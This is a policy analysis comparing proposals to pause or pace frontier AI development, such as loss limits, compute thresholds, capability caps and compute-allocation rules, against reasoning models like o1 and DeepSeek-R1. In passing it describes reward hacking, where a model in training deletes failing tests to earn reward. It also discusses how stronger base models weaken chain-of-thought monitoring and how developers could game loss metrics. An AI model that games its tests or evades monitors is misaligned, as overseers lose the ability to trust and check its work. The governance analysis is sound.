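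Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The difference matters for regulation because a limit on compute restrains larger runs but does little about better methods. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Better methods must therefore matter a good deal, at least at Anthropic.

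### Kaplan's reply

Several researchers welcomed OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit under many schemes for pacing AI. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz agreed that perplexity was useful but said it missed "at least half the picture". He urged Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain what it would measure instead.

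Anthropic did both on 4 December, in Kaplan's reply. Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from developing their own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is the reasoning-model problem. In Kaplan's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on Anthropic's index, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 also gained ten points over GPT-4o, but mainly through larger pretraining. A limit on loss would have applied to OpenAI's gain but not Anthropic's. Kaplan adds that a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

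Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make loss look worse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news summary, says that changes to training could raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

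A subtler trick would be to take 10% off the probability of every plausible next token and spread it over tokens that almost never occur. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model at 0.76 would appear to be at 0.865. The order of the plausible tokens would stay the same, and the company could undo the change at any time. An inspector with access to the weights might notice this, but changes to the training data would be harder to detect. The format of the test could also affect the result. O’Shei (2026) similarly objects, in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, that the figure varies with the tokenizer, the vocabulary and the data.

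These tricks matter a great deal if a company wants to evade a limit, but less if it adopts the limit voluntarily and in good faith, because a developer that wants to know its true loss can measure it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Suppose a model in one of them has to repair a program and is rewarded when the program passes its tests, but can also edit the tests. If it deletes a failing test, it earns the reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat again. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

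Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might not by itself make models much more capable. If a company had split its training compute evenly between the two, moving all of it to reinforcement learning would double the amount used there. At the rate Ord read from OpenAI's charts, about 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase, doubling would add only 4.5 points. The move would matter more if researchers also switched to reinforcement learning and found better methods or built environments for new kinds of work. More environments would also mean more chances for the kind of flaw that worries Kaplan.

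OpenAI's pause in August fits Kaplan's concern, since the company treated large reinforcement learning runs as especially risky. But flawed environments show only that badly designed reinforcement learning is dangerous. To show that a limit on loss would increase the risk, one would have to compare two ways of reaching the same capability: a weaker base model with more reinforcement learning and a stronger base model with less.

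There is some evidence that a stronger base model makes a reasoning model harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so someone reading their chain of thought would see less of what they are doing. A model with a weaker base has to write out more of its reasoning on a hard problem, where a monitor can read it, although what it writes may not reflect its real reasons.

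This supports Pachocki's choice of milestone. If lower loss makes chain-of-thought monitoring less effective, it makes sense to hold loss where it is until a successor exists. A limit on loss would preserve some of the value of written reasoning, but it would also encourage more of the training that can teach a model to cheat.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability measure would register the gains of o1, o3 and the Sonnet models, but developers can measure capability only after training, whereas they can forecast a base model's loss. Capability scores also depend on benchmarks that become too easy as models improve, which was one of Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss.

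The two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki's limits would use measurements besides loss, and Kaplan does not want to discard loss. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so their figures can show only whose loss is falling faster.

### The same limit in 2024 and in 2026

The renewed progress in pretraining complicates the lesson of o1 and o3. If developers had agreed in mid-2024 not to let their models' loss fall more than 0.03 below that of the best model then available, OpenAI's limit, starting from GPT-4o, would have been 0.874. GPT-4.5, at about 0.876, would have barely complied. o1, o3 and, at the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 would have complied easily, so the agreement would have permitted the whole rise of OpenAI's reasoning models.

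A limit the same distance below the newer model's loss of 0.76 would be 0.73. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that limit in about ten weeks, compared with more than sixteen months at the old rate. A limit on loss would therefore restrict much more work at the end of 2026 than it would have in 2024. It could also stop OpenAI before it reached the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

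Ivanov estimates that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year among the 19 open reasoning models in the study when base-model loss was held constant. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a likely range of 35% to 75%, so if closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

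The rate could be higher for closed models if developers moved their effort into post-training. It could also be lower, because some open models have learned from the outputs of models with increasingly strong bases, and a limit that applied to every company would prevent this.

Starting a pause later also leaves developers with a better base model to work on. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a company that stopped at a loss of 0.73 would probably get more from further post-training than one that stopped at GPT-4o's level. It could also keep looking for better pretraining methods in small runs, a problem that Lorica picks out from Kaplan's reply. When the limit moved, the company could apply those methods all at once, much as OpenAI may have done with Spud. Under Pachocki's series of limits, such a jump would stop at the next limit, if the developers kept to it.

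Whether the scheme could catch reasoning models would depend on how developers combine loss with the other measurements. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145 on Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 crosses only the capability limit. The rule would catch both models if crossing either limit triggered a pause, and neither if a model had to cross both.

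## What each definition of a pause would have caught

A loss limit and a capability limit can lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-4.5 and o3. The table below compares five definitions of a pause across five models. o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 improved mainly through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 improved mainly through larger pretraining, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had some continued pretraining as well as more post-training.

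A definition needs a number before anyone can apply it, and the numbers here are only examples. "Caught" means the rule would have forbidden the model or its base model, and "unknown" means public evidence does not settle whether it would have.

| Definition | o1 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new pretraining run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations from 1 June 2024 | Allowed, very probably | Unknown | Caught, very probably | Unknown | Caught, very probably |
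| Total training compute of at most 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Unknown | Unknown | Allowed | Caught, very probably | Allowed, almost certainly |
| Pretraining loss no lower than 0.89 on OpenAI's code | Allowed | Allowed | Unknown | Caught | Unknown |
| Capability at most 5 index points above GPT-4o | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught, very probably |
| At most 20% of a company's compute for capabilities research | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |

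### Why the verdicts differ

The pretraining rule would have allowed o1, because its base model very probably existed by June 2024. It would have caught both DeepSeek models, because V3-Base very probably didn't exist yet. The rule's effect on o3 is unclear because OpenAI has not named its base model. GPT-4.5's training text ends in October 2023, so OpenAI may have begun the training run before June 2024. If so, a ban on new runs would have let that run finish.

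The size limit matters as much as the date. Training V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A pause that applied only to runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would have let DeepSeek train V3-Base and R1 on schedule.

A cap on total training compute would also count reinforcement learning, but a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still not have caught R1, even with all its published post-training included. That post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, enough for at most 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at the chips' theoretical maximum speed. R1's total, including pretraining, is therefore at most 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half the threshold. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have needed more than eight times as many chip-hours of post-training, even at that maximum speed, which real training never achieves.

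A different cap would not have helped much. To allow V3-Base but stop R1, it would have had to lie between 3.3 and 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the real range was probably much narrower. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would have stopped R1 only by stopping V3-Base, and it would also have stopped weaker models such as Meta's Llama 3 70B.

V3.1 would have crossed the cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations through continued pretraining only if DeepSeek had added about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used to pretrain V3. Whether o1 and o3 would have crossed it depends on GPT-4o's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4o took as much as GPT-4, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would have exceeded the cap before any reasoning training.

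Raising the cap to 10<sup>26</sup> would have allowed o1 and o3, unless their reinforcement learning took four times as much compute as pretraining. It would probably still have caught GPT-4.5, since Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes it as a further tenfold increase in pretraining. The cap would restrict Anthropic little, because most of its 2026 models stayed below it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

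No loss limit could have stopped R1 without also stopping the V3 chat model, because both are built on V3-Base and so share its loss figure. Outsiders can measure V3-Base's loss on their own text, because its weights are public, but not on OpenAI's private code.

The capability cap does separate V3 from R1. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 4.3 points above GPT-4o and R1 scored 10.9 above it. o1 and o3 were further ahead, and GPT-4.5 gained 10 points on Anthropic's version of the index. DeepSeek released V3.1 between two models that scored 13.2 and 16.2 points above GPT-4o, so V3.1 very probably exceeded the cap too. But DeepSeek would already have had R1's weights when it found out that R1 exceeded the cap.

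The limit on capabilities research reduces the computing power available for the work rather than forbidding particular models. If DeepSeek had owned only the 2,048 chips it used for V3, a 20% limit would have left it about 410. Training V3 would have taken more than nine months instead of two. R1-Zero and R1, which ran on 512 chips, would have taken about 15 days instead of 12.

A pause under the widest of the five definitions would have delayed R1 considerably if the pause had started before V3-Base existed, but hardly at all if it had started afterwards. This estimate leaves out experiments, which would also count towards the limit and may have used more compute than the final runs.

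### A pretraining pause from June 2024 or January 2025

The next table assumes a worldwide pause that forbids new pretraining runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, lets existing runs finish and leaves post-training free.

| Model | Pause from 1 June 2024 | Pause from 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Appears | Already released |
| o3 | Uncertain, but a similar model probably appears | Probably appears |
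| DeepSeek-R1 | Very probably does not appear | Appears |
| GPT-4.5 | Uncertain | Almost certainly appears |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Very probably does not appear | Depends on the rule for continued pretraining |
| OpenAI's 2026 models with a loss below 0.8 | Very probably do not appear | Very probably do not appear |

Under the June pause, OpenAI could still have built o1 on GPT-4o, and probably a close equivalent of o3, even if the real o3 had a newer base. Anthropic could probably have released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose loss was nearly the same as that of a model Anthropic released in June 2024.

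DeepSeek would have had to use an older base model. Its failures with small models suggest it would have produced something weaker than R1, although it could have tried larger open models from Meta or Alibaba. The June pause would therefore have stopped the Chinese company that was catching up and left OpenAI with a larger lead.

The frontier would have kept advancing under a pause defined by pretraining. If OpenAI had matched o3 using GPT-4o's base model, its score on Epoch AI's index would have risen during the pause about three times as fast as the best scores did before reasoning models.

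A pause starting in January would not have stopped R1, GPT-4.5 or o3. DeepSeek had already released V3, so R1 would still have followed within three weeks of the pause. OpenAI must have finished pretraining GPT-4.5 some time before its February release, since it still had to post-train and test the model. It had already shown a version of o3 in December.

A pause on new pretraining would have set OpenAI back only slightly for about a year. The company's pretraining loss was falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026, so thirteen months without new pretraining would have left its loss about 0.024 higher, which is less than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, but a pause would have given it an incentive to train that stronger base model to reason.

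The pause would have become much more restrictive in 2026, when OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly. A developer limited to the base models of January 2025 would have needed to match the newer ones with post-training alone, and nobody knows whether it could have.

### What researchers concluded about compute thresholds

Caputo described the regulatory problem in February 2025, a few weeks after R1, using "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest capability that companies can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If data or money runs short there, the leaders slow down and other companies catch up. Leading models were then using around 15 trillion of the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens, yet companies already seemed to be running into trouble.

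A government can watch the companies that train the most capable models when there are only a handful of them. This becomes harder if many companies can reach the same level and then improve their models by other methods, because the government has to watch all of them or miss some. Caputo suggests monitoring methods instead, because there are probably fewer ways to improve models than companies trying to improve them. A regulator that had studied reinforcement learning after o1 would have known what to look for at DeepSeek.

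The compute threshold in the European law matters even though it is not the only trigger. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo argues that the Commission has too few staff to evaluate every model, so the compute figure will in practice help decide which ones it examines. R1 was below that figure, so someone would have had to notice it some other way.

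Caputo also asked whether the new period would be a short interlude before scaling returned. Reinforcement learning soon became expensive, which favoured large companies again, and OpenAI began making progress in pretraining again in early 2026. The warning about crowding therefore fits R1 better than the frontier of late 2026. A rule written for only one of these periods would have failed in the other.

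Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concentrates on the computation spent when people use a model. As a rule of thumb, Ord converts extra inference into an equivalent amount of pretraining:

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{pretraining}} + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

Here *k* is how many times more inference compute the model uses than usual. If a model pretrained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations uses 10,000 times more inference, the formula gives 10<sup>26.8</sup>, or roughly the 10<sup>27</sup> in Ord's example. The model would perform like one trained with compute well above both the European and American thresholds, but would legally remain below them.

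R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o on recent mathematics contests. If GPT-4o stands in for an ordinary chat model, Ord's formula raises V3-Base's 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is above the European threshold, whereas adding R1's training compute to V3-Base's left the total far below it. The formula is crude, and Ord warns against relying on it too much, since the benefit of longer thinking varies greatly between tasks.

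Counting inference compute also creates a problem because the amount depends on the user. The same model could be under the threshold when it answers a short question and over it when it works on a proof. Ord points out that this would shift thresholds from regulating dangerous models to regulating dangerous uses.

Ord suggests a compromise that would cover any model pretrained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and any model above a lower threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, whose post-training lets it benefit from long thinking. This rule gives sensible results for the five cases. The lower threshold covers R1 and V3.1, and also o1 and o3 if GPT-4o took even roughly as much compute as GPT-4. The higher threshold probably covers GPT-4.5.

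The weak point is deciding which post-training qualifies. DeepSeek trained the V3 chat model on some reasoning examples from an early R1-series model, so people could dispute whether even V3 counts. A measured test would be clearer than a description of the training. Regulators could, for instance, include any model whose score rises by a set amount when it is allowed to write ten times as many tokens.

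Ord also considers what happens if companies use long thinking to make better training data. A reasoning model can write many solutions, keep the correct ones and add them to the next base model's pretraining data. A pretraining-only pause would block that route. But a company could instead train the existing model on the solutions, then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Search improved the model's choice of moves, and further training taught it to choose those moves without search. DeepSeek did something similar once, when it trained V3-Base on correct solutions from a reasoning model built on the same base.

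In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) wanted to keep thresholds and close four gaps in them. A developer can stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, training a model on another's outputs, enlarging an existing model, or spending more on inference. They estimated how much training compute each method saves and proposed adjusting the compute counted toward the threshold accordingly.

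Their proposal for fine-tuning would have missed R1. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they had found a statistically significant improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning used 14.4%. R1's post-training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training, and probably a smaller share of the operations. Their example fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, all predate reasoning models.

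Their other adjustments might have caught R1. They suggested allowing for up to about a tenfold saving in compute when one model learns from another. R1 learned partly from R1-Zero's solutions, and ten times V3-Base's compute is 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. They also estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. But these are rough averages from experiments done for other purposes, and a developer could dispute each of them.

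A California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. R1's post-training used at most 3% of that many operations, and its base model was too small to be covered. An earlier draft of the bill also included smaller models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The legislature removed that clause, which was the part best suited to covering a cheap reasoning model.

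How much a threshold should fall is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pretraining achieve the same performance as $200 million of pretraining with older methods. A regulator could lower the threshold by the same factor, but would have to lower it again after the next such improvement.

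In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the main regimes (the European law, the revoked American order and the British guidelines) all leave inference out of their thresholds. Of 20 possible ways to monitor or control inference, 15 could use technology that companies already sell, but none would work adequately against a government determined to run a model in secret.

### The wider definitions of 2026

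By July 2026, the discussion had moved from pausing large training runs to "pacing" AI development as a whole. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's newsletter, reprints the letter and reports 1,224 signatures. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed, and later disagreed in public about how to measure the pace.

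The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown at that time. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes a request for tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter sets no threshold and does not single out pretraining. It concerns AI that automates AI research, which could come from any stage of training, so it provides no basis for deciding whether a pause would have covered the five models.

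The following week, the AI Futures Project defined pacing as controlling when companies in a jurisdiction develop AI above a specified capability level. This definition covers any training method, so a model that reached the level through reinforcement learning would count just like GPT-4.5.

To enforce it, the group would start with a temporary halt and then move to other controls. One is a rule on how companies divide their computing power, for example at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would measure capability, perhaps with an index like Epoch AI's, and change the shares if progress was too fast. With 5% of the 2,048 chips, DeepSeek's final runs for R1-Zero and R1 would have taken about two months.

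Reinforcement learning needs special attention under such a rule because it consists largely of running the model. A company could let an outside customer generate and score attempts at problems, which would look like ordinary customer use, then buy the results as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

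Another of its options would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow the use of one model to build the next, but would not limit how capable a new model could be. Read strictly, it would have made DeepSeek wait nine months before using R1-Zero's solutions to train R1. In the long term, the group prefers a limit on assessed risk, with independent experts working inside each company, though it admits that a government or company could corrupt such judgements more easily.

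*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to count the compute. A company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to serving customers whose conversations feed back into training. A slowdown in this example would cut the combined 66% to 20% and move much of the difference to serving customers.

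Definitions based on chip-hours count any work that improves capabilities, including experiments, data generation and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, so no company could escape them by calling a pretraining run something else. Measuring chip-hours instead of operations also suits reasoning models, because reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's looks much smaller in operations than in chip-hours.

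### Objections to the test

Few real proposals would have paused only pretraining, so the test might seem to refute a position hardly anyone held. The 2023 letter, PauseAI's proposal and Pachocki's limits were all broader, and the five cases do not show that any of them would have failed as written.

Reasoning models show that if a government enforces only the compute clause, which is the easiest to measure, the result is close to a pretraining-only pause. Supporters of a broad proposal therefore need to explain how they would enforce its capability clause.

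A stronger objection is that reasoning training was a one-time gain. In mid-2024, developers had good base models and had barely begun to improve them with reinforcement learning. If a pause started later, developers would already have made much of that improvement. DeepSeek's progress did slow after the first large step to R1, and Ord's estimates suggest that each further gain takes far more compute.

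But in late 2026 the companies also have much better base models than GPT-4o. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build still more capable AI despite a limit on loss. Nobody has tested this, and the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues covered only small models. Companies use up the easy improvements over time, but every new base model makes more of them possible, so the number available in mid-2024 is weak evidence of the number available now.

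Even an incomplete pause could be worth having. If progress at a fixed loss ran at about half the usual speed, as Ivanov estimated for open models, two years of ordinary progress would take almost four. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit for this reason, though they rank it below other ways of slowing down. They argue that a limit that misses some routes to progress is incomplete but not harmful.

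They worry more that companies would save up better pretraining methods during the pause, and that a rival could steal them. The pause would be a mistake only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, which extends the rule well beyond large pretraining runs.

The dated cases limit how far Ivanov's estimate applies. The slowdown from a pretraining-only pause depends on how fast pretraining would have improved without the pause, and the people drafting the rule cannot know that.

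Wider definitions are harder to verify. An outsider who watched electricity use or chip purchases might notice V3's pretraining but could easily miss the much smaller job of training R1-Zero and R1. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think the error could be about 6% with stronger auditing.

At a large company, a 6% margin of error in the audit could hide a lot of reinforcement learning. Running 200,000 chips, the number xAI used for Grok 4, for two weeks comes to about 67 million chip-hours. Six percent of that is 4 million, enough to repeat R1's published post-training 27 times if the chips were similar. The audit would still be useful, because advancing today's frontier takes far more compute than R1 did. But another method that needs little compute and is as productive as early reasoning training could fit within the margin of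 error, so auditors would also need to test the models.

The wider rules would also restrict useful and harmless work. The last stage of R1's training made the model both more helpful and less harmful, but it counts as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's definition because it made the model more useful. A company near its limit might cut such training first. To avoid judging each project, the AI Futures Project would set aside compute for safety research and require companies to publish the results, so that their competitors also get any advance in capability. However, companies might keep their most realistic safety experiments out of the programme to protect trade secrets.
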